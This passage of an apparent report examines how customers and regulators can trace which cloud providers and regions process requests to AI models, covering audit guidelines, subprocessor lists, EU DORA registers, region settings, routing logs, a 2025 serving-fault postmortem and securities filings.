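None of these four schemes was written to find out where a model runs. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, comes closer. It lists controls for companies that build, host or use AI. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes version 1.1, which includes a 320-question questionnaire and voluntary guidelines for auditors.

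The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* is written for auditors of AI developers. Its "Data Location" control requires a company to document the physical places where it stores, processes and backs up data. The auditor should verify that the developer keeps authoritative, accurate and complete records of where it stores model data and training datasets. The control's ten audit steps mainly cover storage, but a developer can store a dataset in one place and train on it in another. Several of the steps deal with ethics or bias, which have little to do with location.

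The control on suppliers is more promising. The auditor should confirm that the developer has an up-to-date inventory of every outside company involved in developing, training, deploying and maintaining its models, including those that supply computing infrastructure or host the models. That inventory would largely show which providers a developer uses for training and serving. Another control requires supplier contracts to specify the location of the service and include a right to audit. For subprocessors, the auditor should sample data flows and check that the developer told customers about each one before processing began.

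Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), the auditor should check a range of entries from the provider's location records. The provider must also catalogue all its relevant equipment at every site, but for that control the auditor is only instructed to read the policy and find out whether the registers are "stored and accessed securely", not to compare them with the machines on site. For a control on disclosing subprocessors' access to personal data, the guidelines say real cases should be rare and allow the auditor to test a theoretical one instead, so a provider could pass without the auditor tracing an actual disclosure.

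An auditor who followed these guidelines carefully would know far more about a developer's cloud providers than any customer does. Customers might learn little of this, because the auditor checks that the inventory exists and is accurate, and the guidelines don't require the developer to publish it.

### Whether reports are good enough

Shared reports seem to be the only workable option for ordinary customers, largely because of the number of audits they could otherwise request. If a developer has 100,000 business customers and 1% use their right to a yearly audit, the developer faces 1,000 audits a year, or about four every working day. Each one would bring more outsiders close to other customers' data. A professional auditor who spends weeks on a company's records will also probably learn more than a customer who visits for two days, and servers look much the same whoever is renting them.

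The main objection is that auditors test a developer's controls, not the location of its models. A developer that reviews its suppliers every year, encrypts its data and approves every change could receive a clean opinion wherever its model runs. The developer also pays the auditor and chooses what the report covers.

A SOC 2 audit can test where a developer processes requests, although typical reports do not. The auditor judges controls against the commitments a company has made to its customers. If a developer promises to process certain requests only in the EU, it can adopt a control for that promise, and the auditor can check a sample of routing records against it. A large customer could make such a control a condition of its contract, and every other customer who received the report would benefit. The evidence would still be a sample from a past period, and the auditor would still depend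 on the cloud provider's records to establish each machine's region.

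## Tracing the suppliers behind embedded and resold models

When a model is built into another product, such as a word processor or contract-review tool, a customer that wants to know whose machines process its data has to trace the supply chain one company at a time, using documents each company wrote for its direct customers.

### From a bank to a building

Suppose a bank in Utrecht pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Its lawyers use Copilot to summarise loan agreements, and some choose Claude from the menu of models. Microsoft passes their requests to Anthropic, which runs Claude on a cloud provider's machines, in a data centre that may belong to another company.

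| Link | Where the bank can find the next name | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank to Microsoft | Its own contract and invoices | A record of which documents went to Claude, unless it kept one |
| Microsoft to Anthropic | Microsoft's administrator settings and subprocessor list | The names of Anthropic's suppliers |
| Anthropic to the cloud provider | Anthropic's subprocessor list, which includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Which of the three handles requests from Copilot |
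| Cloud provider to the building's owner | Usually nowhere | The site and its owner |

The third link is harder to trace. Microsoft's February 2025 subprocessor list (Microsoft, 2025), which predates Anthropic's addition, gives each company's service, activity, processing locations, address and parent company, but not its suppliers. A similar entry for Anthropic would not identify its cloud providers, so the bank has to consult Anthropic's own list. That list gives the location for all three clouds as "Worldwide", and it isn't clear whether it covers Copilot, which is Microsoft's product.

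The bank could also ask Microsoft. The EDPB thinks a controller should have the name of every subprocessor in the chain, and that its processor should supply those names. But Microsoft might give the same three names, because a developer that moves work between clouds has reason to list all of those clouds.

Companies usually have no duty to name the last supplier in the chain, the data centre's landlord. A landlord that supplies only a building, power and cooling does not process personal data, so it is not a subprocessor. For example, OpenAI's subprocessor list includes Oracle, but its cloud entries do not include Crusoe or Blue Owl, which own the Abilene site that Oracle leases. Microsoft discloses more than most about its own data centres. Its 2025 list includes the Microsoft company responsible for them in each country, such as Microsoft Datacenter Netherlands B.V., but this is little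 help in tracing a request that went to Amazon.

### Claude in Copilot

Microsoft added Claude to Copilot on 24 September 2025, at first only in Researcher, which compiles reports, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents. Microsoft (2025) said the models were "hosted outside Microsoft-managed environments", and Anthropic's *Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot* used the same phrase. Neither announcement named a cloud provider. Two days later the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) wrote that Claude was hosted on AWS, as did TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 users can now choose between ChatGPT and Claude*. They may well have been right, since Amazon was one of Anthropic's main cloud providers.

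Microsoft customers who turned on Claude in 2025 had to accept Anthropic's commercial terms. Microsoft warned them that its own commitments on data location, auditing and service levels would not apply. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) criticised the lack of audit detail on when Researcher had used Claude. Without that detail, a bank would struggle to work out which client files had left Microsoft's systems.

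According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, the new setting appeared on 8 December 2025, and Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor on 7 January 2026. Since then, Microsoft's data-protection terms have covered most use of Claude in Copilot. The bank gained stronger promises from Microsoft but lost its direct contract with Anthropic for these models, along with any right under it to hear from Anthropic about a new cloud provider or to audit the company. It now depends on Microsoft for notice of such changes and for audits.

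Claude continued to run outside Microsoft's machines after Anthropic became a subprocessor. Microsoft promises that "data does not leave Microsoft" only for a separate category of models that it hosts on Azure and operates itself, such as those in its Azure OpenAI service. Claude also remained outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep and handle data from Microsoft 365 and other online services inside the EU and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. On 7 January 2026, the day the new arrangement began, Microsoft added Anthropic's models to its documentation of continuing transfers out of the boundary.

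Microsoft therefore left Claude off in the EU, EFTA and the UK unless an administrator turned it on. For Azure SRE Agent, a tool for keeping cloud software running, Microsoft requires European customers who choose Anthropic to acknowledge that their data may go outside the boundary, including to the United States.

*Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced on 5 November that Claude processing for EU and EFTA customers would move into the boundary by the end of the year. Customers who already use Claude don't need to do anything. Microsoft will turn Claude on by default on 9 December for customers who have never changed the setting, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). It is unclear from the published dates whether every customer's processing will have moved by then,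 so a cautious administrator might keep Claude off until Microsoft confirms the move.

Lamanna, who runs Copilot at Microsoft, did not say which company's data centres would do the work. The boundary he describes is a commitment about geography, and the announcement does not rule out a European data centre belonging to Amazon or Google. The bank in Utrecht will know much more about where the work is done than it did in 2025, but it still won't know which provider does it.

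Microsoft will also turn Claude on by default for British customers on the same day, but Anthropic processes their data in the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, citing an article in The Register). The move does not help them because the UK is outside the EU Data Boundary.

The answer also depends on which Claude model the lawyer selects. On 1 May 2026, Microsoft closed the old setting for using Anthropic under Anthropic's own terms, but it has kept a similar arrangement for some advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic stores data from these models, mostly for up to 30 days. Microsoft treats Anthropic as an independent processor rather than a subprocessor for them, and its customer agreement does not cover that data. These models stay off by default everywhere, and Topedia Blog confirms that the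 December change does not affect them. Claude now being "in the boundary" is therefore not a good reason for an administrator to turn them on.

Microsoft also sells Claude through Foundry, its service for companies that build their own software on AI models. *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026) is a question posted on Microsoft's help forum in April 2026. In it, Sondre pointed out that Claude in Foundry ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic, whereas Amazon and Google ran Claude on their own. Microsoft has since made Claude generally available in Foundry and describes that service as "hosted on Azure". In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the service still had no European data zone. InfoQ quoted an IT architect at a cancer-care provider who was using OpenAI's models on Azure because his organisation needed a guarantee of processing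 in the EU.

A customer who buys Claude from Microsoft may get it from Azure in one product and from another cloud in a different product, so the Foundry announcement is good evidence about Foundry but almost none about Copilot.

### Resellers that choose a host for each request

Some resellers can change the host from one request to the next. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to many companies' models through a single API. The choice of host is widest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because many hosts sell the same model at different prices. OpenRouter's documented default is to avoid hosts with recent outages and then choose at random, favouring cheaper hosts with odds inversely proportional to the square of the price.

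Suppose three reliable hosts charge $2, $3 and $6 for the same amount of text. They receive requests in proportion to the inverse square of their prices, or 9 to 4 to 1, so out of 1,400 requests about 900 go to the first, 400 to the second and 100 to the third. If the third host cuts its price to $2, its share rises from 7% to 41%. About a third of the customer's requests now go to a different host, although the customer has not changed a setting or signed anything.

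OpenRouter records which host answered each request. Customers can also restrict their requests to hosts they name, or exclude hosts that keep data. A customer who uses these features may know more about a single request than the bank knows about Copilot. However, the record gives only the host's name, and a small host often rents its machines from another company. Some hosts charge nothing, and a customer should check whether they keep prompts or train on them in return.

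Identifying the host is harder for someone who uses OpenRouter through another product. If the maker of a contract-review tool sends its requests through OpenRouter, a law firm using the tool cannot see the routing records. The firm depends on the toolmaker to disclose that it uses OpenRouter and to name every host that might receive a request.

### The register that EU banks must keep

The most developed duty to trace technology suppliers is in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It does not cover law firms. Article 28 requires each financial company to keep a register of information on all its contracts for information and communication technology services. The European Commission set the register's format in late 2024. The main fields would apply to the bank's use of Claude in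 Copilot as follows.

| Field | What the bank enters | Does a new cloud behind Claude change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and provider | The Microsoft contract and the Microsoft company that signed it | No |
| Type of service | One of 19 codes, such as software as a service; none is specific to AI models | No |
| Start date, end date and notice periods | Those of the Microsoft contract | No |
| Countries of service, storage and processing | The countries Microsoft has given | Only if the country changes too |
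| Function supported and reliance on the service | What the bank uses Copilot for, and how badly it needs it | No |
| Supply chain | Each company's identity, its rank and the company it supplies | Yes, in some cases |
| Assessment | Date of the last audit, exit plan, possible replacements | No |

Ranks show how far each supplier is from the bank. Microsoft, which signed the contract, has rank 1. Anthropic would have rank 2 and its cloud provider rank 3. If Claude ran on Azure, Microsoft would appear in the chain twice, as the bank's supplier and as Anthropic's.

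The bank has to record subcontractors only if the service supports a critical or important function. A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially damage the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. Even then, the bank records only subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, meaning that a failure on their part would impair its security or continuity. A tool that summarises loan agreements may well not support a critical or important function, in which case Microsoft could be the only company recorded in the chain. A system that decides loan applications would be much more likely to support one.

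Suppose the function qualifies and the bank has listed Anthropic at rank 2 and Amazon and Google at rank 3. The bank should add a row if it learns that Anthropic has started using Azure for these requests, and remove Amazon's row if Anthropic stops using Amazon for them. But the register doesn't change if Anthropic moves most of the requests from Amazon to Google. The supply-chain rows have no field for the model, each provider's share of the work or a subcontractor's start date. They also leave out a cloud provider that only trained the model, because the bank's service doesn't depend on that provider.

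Supervisors normally collect the registers once a year, so they may hear of a change long after the bank does. Data quality is also a problem. In a 2024 trial, the EU's financial supervisory authorities found that only 6.5% of the registers they analysed passed every data check, although half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks. Banks have had practice since then, but they can't correct an entry for a supplier they don't know about.

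### Consent, access and supervision under DORA

DORA's contract rules may reveal a change of cloud better than the register does. Under Article 30, every contract for these services must specify the countries or regions where the provider and its subcontractors deliver the service and process data. The provider must give notice before changing them, even when the function is not critical. The bank should therefore hear about a move from Ireland to the United States, but a move between two clouds in Ireland would not trigger the duty to give notice.

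A further set of EU rules from 2025 covers subcontracting for critical or important functions. The bank must assess in advance whether its supplier can identify the subcontractors in the chain. The supplier must announce material changes in subcontracting and may make them only if the bank approves or does not object within the notice period. If the supplier makes them anyway, the bank can terminate the contract. OpenAI's standard terms, by comparison, let a customer object but do not stop OpenAI from using the new provider in the meantime.

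The word "material" is the weak point. Replacing Anthropic with another developer would surely be a material change, but Microsoft could reasonably argue that a shift between two clouds already in the chain is not. The supervisory authorities had also proposed an article on monitoring the whole chain of subcontractors. The Commission rejected it in January 2025 because it went beyond the authorities' mandate, and the final rules omit it.

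For critical or important functions, the contract must also give the bank and its supervisors unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and subcontractors must grant the same rights. In principle, the bank could follow the chain of suppliers to Anthropic and then to the cloud provider. Banks can share the cost by auditing a supplier together. They can also use certificates and outside reports such as SOC 2, but may not rely on those alone indefinitely.

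Finally, the EU directly supervises the most important suppliers. The supervisory authorities use the registers to identify the companies the financial sector depends on. Their first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It also included Equinix and Digital Realty's InterXion, which run data centres, so the list extends to the end of the supply chain.

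For each critical provider, one of the authorities acts as lead overseer. It can demand documents and inspect premises. If a provider refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. An overseer could presumably ask Amazon which of its European regions serve Claude to banks. The overseer's recommendations are not binding, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using a service. These powers do not give banks a right to see what the overseer learns.

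### Bills of materials for software and AI

Software makers can trace what goes into a product with a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components with their versions and suppliers. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search these lists to find out which of its products contain it. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and both now have fields for AI models.

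SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, can record a model's type, settings, limitations, known risks and training datasets. It has a free-text field for information about training and separate fields for the energy used in training, fine-tuning and inference. A developer could write "trained on Google Cloud in Oregon" in the free-text field, but SPDX 3.0 has no dedicated field for the provider or the place, so a customer's software can't reliably search for either.

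CycloneDX comes closer because its model card can record the energy used for training and the organisation that supplied it, including that organisation's address. A customer could therefore learn which electricity company powered the training run, but not whose computers were used.

CycloneDX is better suited to serving. It can describe an online service by its provider, its network addresses and the kinds of data that flow in and out, and can nest one service inside another. The maker of a contract-review tool could list Claude as a service from Anthropic, with a cloud provider's service nested beneath it. The format has no specific field for the region where the model runs, although a network address sometimes contains the region's name. The toolmaker can record the cloud provider only if Anthropic has told it which one is in use.

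Government work has focused on the components themselves. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft list of minimum elements for software bills of materials in August 2025. Its fields include the producer, the component's name and version, a digital fingerprint of the file, and its licence, but there is no field for where a program runs. The G7 countries' cybersecurity working group also published a shared vision for AI bills of materials in 2025, intended to make the AI supply chain more transparent and its vulnerabilities easier to find.

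A bill of materials suits training better than serving. Training is over by the time the developer releases a model, so the developer could record the provider and location once, and the entry would stay correct for that version of the weights. Serving can move to another cloud an hour after someone creates the file. Both formats allow custom entries, so a large customer could ask in its contract with a developer for training locations, and for an updated list of serving providers whenever they change.

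## Region settings and the routing of requests between providers

Supplier lists, audit reports and registers show which companies may handle a customer's requests, and software then routes each request. Customers can limit where requests can go through region settings, and some services give them a record of where each request went.

### From the customer's program to a chip

Suppose the recruitment firm's program asks OpenAI's API to summarize a job application. The program encrypts the request and sends it to OpenAI's web address. From there, the request typically takes the following path.

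| Stage | What happens | Who can see where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Network entry | A server removes the encryption so that other software can read the request | The developer and the company that runs the entry point |
| Gateway | Software checks the customer's account, usage limits and region settings | The developer |
| Choice of pool | Software picks a group of machines that have the right model loaded | The developer |
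| Computation | Chips run the model and generate the answer | The developer and, in part, the cloud provider |
| Logging and storage | The developer saves usage records and often the text itself | The developer and, in part, whoever supplies the storage |

The pool of machines that a request is sent to normally determines which cloud provider handles it, because the machines in a pool tend to share a site, a type of chip and an owner. The customer can't see which pool was chosen, since the answer comes back through the same web address whichever pool produced it. The cloud provider knows that its machines are busy and who is renting them, but in an ordinary rental it doesn't need to know whose data they are processing.

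A customer who buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock knows in advance which cloud provider will handle the requests. Anthropic says Bedrock runs entirely on infrastructure that AWS controls, so it routes requests only among Amazon's regions.

A request's entry point and the chips that process it can be in different countries. For its American and European addresses, OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service that decrypts requests inside the chosen region. *In-Region Routing*, Moberg's announcement of a regional service from the reseller OpenRouter, warns that some gateways keep only the computation in a region and decrypt the request elsewhere first. OpenRouter sells the stricter version, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the distinction matters to a law firm because anyone who controls the gateway could read the text there. Moberg adds that tools such as web search can also send text out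 of the region.

### Storage and computation at OpenAI

OpenAI lets eligible API customers choose among ten regions for storing their content. It promises to run the model in the chosen region if that region is the United States, Europe, or the United Arab Emirates, where only a few models are available. If the customer chooses one of the other seven, which include the United Kingdom, Japan, and Australia, OpenAI may process and temporarily store content outside it.

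If a company sets its region to the United Kingdom, OpenAI will keep its saved files there but may send the text to another country each time the model runs. It may do this even though its July subprocessor list included four cloud infrastructure suppliers with UK locations.

An OpenAI customer gets regional processing by setting up a project for the region or adding a prefix such as "eu." to the web address. OpenAI charges 10% more for this on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Customers outside the US region also need OpenAI's approval for limits on the logs it keeps to detect abuse, which otherwise hold content for up to 30 days. None of this covers "system data", such as account details, billing records and usage statistics.

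Running a model can also involve storing data. To avoid repeating work on text it has already processed, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machines that ran the model. Even if a customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep no text, these results could therefore remain for a time with the cloud provider that handled the request.

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limits "inference residency" to the work done on GPUs, which stays inside the region. Other processing, such as routing requests and extracting the text from uploaded PDF and Word files, may happen anywhere. If the region is Europe, the full text of a contract could therefore pass through a machine outside Europe before it reaches the model in Europe.

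OpenAI also promised regional storage before it promised regional computation. In November 2025, VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported that business customers could store data in ten regions but could get inference residency only in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* dates inference residency in Europe for ChatGPT to 16 January 2026. A compliance file that has recorded "EU data residency" since 2025 may therefore refer only to storage.

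### Anthropic's location setting

Customers of Anthropic's own API can add a setting called `inference_geo` to each request. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, it has two possible values. With "global", the default, Claude may run in any available location. With "us", it runs only in the United States, and the customer pays 1.1 times the standard rate.

The setting for where requests are processed has no option for Europe, so a European customer who needs processing there has to get Claude through a cloud provider instead. A separate setting controls where data is stored, and its only option is the United States.

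An administrator can restrict a whole workspace to "us", and any request for another location then fails. Requests that use the setting with models older than Claude 4.6 also fail. For a compliance officer, an error is much better than a response produced with the setting ignored.

Companies on certain Enterprise plans can turn on a similar restriction for the Claude apps. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* explains that the restriction covers background work, such as generating conversation titles, but not connected services such as Slack or Google Drive, which process data on their own infrastructure.

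### Regional and global serving at the large clouds

A large cloud provider may run a model in a different region from the one the customer chose. Demand for chips varies by region, and cross-region serving lets the provider use whichever chips are available. On Bedrock, customers control this with a prefix on the model's name, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*. Without a prefix, the request stays in a single region. A prefix such as "us." allows any region on a fixed list for that geography, and "global." allows any commercial region that AWS supports for the model.

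From Sydney, the "au." prefix keeps a request in Australia, while "apac." can send it to any supported region in Asia and the Pacific. AWS says the list of regions behind a geographic prefix will never change, so a customer can check it once and save a copy, but the global list can grow as AWS opens new regions. Global serving also costs less for some models, which gives customers a reason to choose the setting that restricts location least.

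Cross-region serving helps explain why the Vienna translation agency's invoice was poor evidence of location. AWS sets the price by the region where the customer made the request, not the region that processed it. An agency that called a European profile from Frankfurt would pay Frankfurt prices even if Stockholm processed the request. AWS can also route requests to regions that the customer has never enabled, so a disabled region may still have processed the customer's requests.

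Customers might use cross-region serving without setting it up themselves. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in the AWS Service Terms that allows certain AI services to process content in "the optimal AWS Region". The clause refers customers to each service's documentation for details.

Microsoft Foundry offers similar choices through its deployment types. According to Microsoft's definitions, as quoted in September 2026 by the Japanese website Timewell, requests can be processed in any Azure region in the world, within a data zone covering the US, the EU or Asia-Pacific, or within a geography the customer specifies. Microsoft may still move processing between regions inside that geography. Microsoft says stored data stays in the customer's chosen geography under all three options, so the deployment type changes only where the computation happens. For Claude models hosted on Azure, Anthropic's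 documentation describes a US data zone with the same 10% surcharge, but no European one.

On Google Cloud, the web address that the customer's program calls determines the region, according to an October 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Data residency*. By November, Anthropic was distinguishing between Claude models on Google Cloud that Google manages and those that Anthropic manages. Of the two, only the models that Anthropic manages support the `inference_geo` setting. A customer's statement that it uses Claude on Google Cloud is therefore now incomplete unless the customer also says which company manages the models.

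| Service | How the customer sets the location | What the customer can keep as a record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Project setting or web address | The project's region and the address called |
| Anthropic's API | `inference_geo` | A field in each response |
| Bedrock | Prefix on the model's name | A log entry with the region that did the work |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Web address | The address called |
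| Microsoft Foundry | Deployment type | The deployment's configuration |

### Preferences, guarantees and the meaning of Europe

Some region settings are only preferences. Telnyx, which runs AI models in Atlanta, Denver, Paris and Sydney, offers a European web address but says processing in the nearest region "is not guaranteed". By contrast, Moberg explains that a request to one of OpenRouter's regional addresses fails if no host in the region can serve the model. A customer comparing services should ask what happens when the region is full, because a service that treats the region as a preference may then process the request elsewhere.

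Providers also define Europe differently. OpenAI defines it as the European Economic Area plus Switzerland, and OpenRouter adds the United Kingdom. Microsoft says its European data zone covers only EU member states. A model running in London would therefore meet OpenRouter's definition but not OpenAI's, and one running in Oslo would meet both but not Microsoft's.

The developer's nationality doesn't reliably indicate where a request is processed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is available through OpenRouter's American address because other companies run copies of it in American data centres. But a request to an American developer's model might leave the United States if it uses a global setting.

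### A promise about country and a promise about provider

Most of these settings restrict the country but not the provider. Choosing Europe at OpenAI reduces the number of possible providers slightly. Four of the six cloud infrastructure suppliers on its July list had locations in the EEA or Switzerland: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle and Google. If the list was complete and is still current, a customer using the European address can rule out Amazon and Cerebras.

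The reverse can also happen. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, and Amazon bills customers for it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* warned that "data may not reside in AWS" and that requests might go to Anthropic's "primary cloud", which it did not name. A company could therefore sign in and pay through Amazon but have its documents processed on another provider's machines.

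Anthropic says it now uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store content for the service, but workspaces created before 18 September 2026 might still have their processing and storage elsewhere. Two teams at the same company, using the same model and paying through the same Amazon account, could therefore have different promises about the provider if only one created its workspace before that date. Neither team has a promise about the country unless it also sets `inference_geo`.

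Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* adds to the confusion by saying that the service processes data "outside the AWS boundary". This seems to refer at least partly to who operates the service, because Anthropic can operate it on Amazon's machines. Who operates the service also affects audits. AWS excludes Claude Platform on AWS from its own SOC and ISO reports, whereas Bedrock can be within their scope. A customer who needs Amazon to be the only company processing its data should choose Bedrock. Bedrock with a geographic or single-region setting also comes closest to fixing both the provider and the location of processing.

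### Logs of the region that answered

Bedrock also has the most useful routing record. CloudTrail, AWS's log of activity in a customer's account, records each cross-region request in the region where the customer made it. The entry has a field called `inferenceRegion`, which AWS says shows where it processed the request. The translation agency could count its November entries by `inferenceRegion`. If it found 9,200 requests in Frankfurt and 800 in Stockholm, it would have kept the documents in the EU as promised, but its statement to the client that the work ran in Frankfurt would be wrong.

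By default, the agency can look back through only 90 days of logs, so it couldn't use them to answer a client who asks in March about the previous November unless it had arranged to keep them for longer. The entries contain details of each request but not its text, so the agency would also need its own records to match a particular document to a region.

A CloudTrail search for Bedrock calls also has to cover Bedrock's newer entry point, bedrock-mantle. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* lists a different source name for that entry point's log entries, so a search for only the older name would miss them.

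A CloudTrail entry alone does not prove that Amazon's machines ran the model. According to AWS, Claude Platform on AWS also offers CloudTrail logging, but some of that service's processing may happen elsewhere. The customer also has to know which service produced the entry.

Anthropic's responses include an `inference_geo` field that indicates where the model ran, and the customer's program can save it with each answer. But a value of "us" could refer to a machine belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or SpaceX. ChatGPT administrators can look up their workspace's region, but OpenAI describes this as a display of the configured setting, which is weaker evidence than a record of each request.

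All these records come from the companies that route the requests, so they can't show whether those companies are honest. They are good for finding a customer's own mistakes, such as a program that used the wrong prefix, and they would be useful in a dispute.

### Anthropic's orchestration layer

Routing becomes more complicated when a developer can choose among several clouds and kinds of chip. Anthropic's "proprietary orchestration layer" took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus passages that Forlini quotes. The layer covers Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

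Software written for one kind of chip usually needs substantial changes to run well on another, so Anthropic has to prepare and check a version of each model for every kind of chip that serves it. This investment lets it move work to whichever chips are cheap or available. For example, if a large customer's overnight job filled the Trainium machines that normally handle some of the traffic, the routing layer could send other customers' requests to TPUs until morning without changing the model's name or the web address.

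The type of chip is an imperfect clue to the provider. Trainium points to Amazon and a TPU usually points to Google, but nearly every cloud provider offers Nvidia GPUs.

Region settings let customers restrict the routing layer only by geography. A retailer that competes with Amazon can set `inference_geo` to "us" to keep its requests in the United States, but that setting cannot exclude Amazon. To avoid Amazon, the retailer would have to negotiate a special term with Anthropic or buy a version of Claude that another cloud provider runs on its own machines. Anthropic has not published its routing rules, so outsiders can't tell how often the layer moves work between providers or whether it also places training jobs.

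### The serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults in 2025, gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of how the company serves Claude. It explains that Anthropic was then running Claude on Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and selling access through its own API, Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic aimed to give users answers of the same quality on every platform.

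| Fault | What went wrong | Share of requests | Began | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | TPU servers sometimes chose wildly unlikely words or characters | Not published | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler error | Software on TPUs sometimes lost the likeliest next word | Not published | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

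Few requests were misrouted at first, but on 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more of them to the wrong pool. About 30% of people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted varied with how customers had bought the model, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

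Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and each user sent 50, routing every request independently would send about a third of users to the wrong server at least once, but few of them many times. If all of a user's requests followed the first, only 0.8% of users would be affected, but all 50 of their answers would come from the wrong server. Anthropic's routing was somewhere in between, which helps explain why some users complained bitterly while others noticed nothing.

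The corrupted output was easier to spot. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious errors. The corruption affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own API, but not on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

The most obscure error was in the compiler. A model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software then picks at random from the most likely ones. On TPUs, this calculation was spread over many chips and used numbers of different precision, so the chips could get different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped. Anthropic had worked around a version of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a separate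 error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. This error depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed its first fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows that the company was still adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September. Anthropic declared the incident over on 17 September.

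Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

Anthropic needed weeks to find malfunctions even with its own deployment records, and a customer would have a harder time noticing a change of cloud provider. A planned move to another provider that met Anthropic's quality standards might produce no symptoms. Even when customers did see a problem, they could not tell whether the chips, the routing software or the model caused it, although systematic tests from outside can do better than casual use.

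The misrouting also shows how logs can be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. A gateway may record the pool it selected for a request, and a later fault may then send the request elsewhere. A record made by the machine that processed the request would be more reliable.

Sometimes, though, a fault reveals the hardware. The corrupted output affected only TPU servers, so a Thai greeting in an English answer from Anthropic's API in late August 2025 suggests that a TPU produced the answer and that the request probably went to Google's cloud. Customers could infer this only after Anthropic published its explanation in mid-September.

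## Company filings, satellite images and other public evidence

Only customers get routing logs, and they get them from the companies whose claims they want to check. Outsiders can use documents that developers and cloud providers produce for other reasons, such as investor filings and permits for backup generators. They can also use satellite images of the data centres.

An outsider usually starts with the developer's filings, if it has any, and looks for suppliers' names, amounts and dates. The outsider then searches each likely supplier's filings for the developer's name, or for an unnamed customer whose contract has the same value. Permits and satellite images help establish whether the promised capacity exists yet.

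### What securities law brings into view

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them.

| Document | When a company files it | What it may reveal about hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Form S-1, which contains the prospectus | Before it first sells shares to the public | Large contracts with suppliers or customers, and the risks of depending on them |
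| Form 8-K | Usually within four business days of certain events | A new contract that is material and outside the ordinary course of business |
| Forms 10-Q and 10-K | Every quarter and every year | Revenue from very large customers, and changes in commitments |

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That depends partly on the filing company's size, so a contract can be material for the supplier but not for the developer, or the other way round.

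Under US accounting standards, a listed company must disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and how much that customer paid, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Companies may also have to publish their most important contracts, although they can black out immaterial terms that they treat as confidential.

A prospectus is better evidence than a press release because the company and the people who sign it can be liable to investors for material errors or omissions. However, it can still change before the sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states on its cover that its information "is not complete and may be changed". Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

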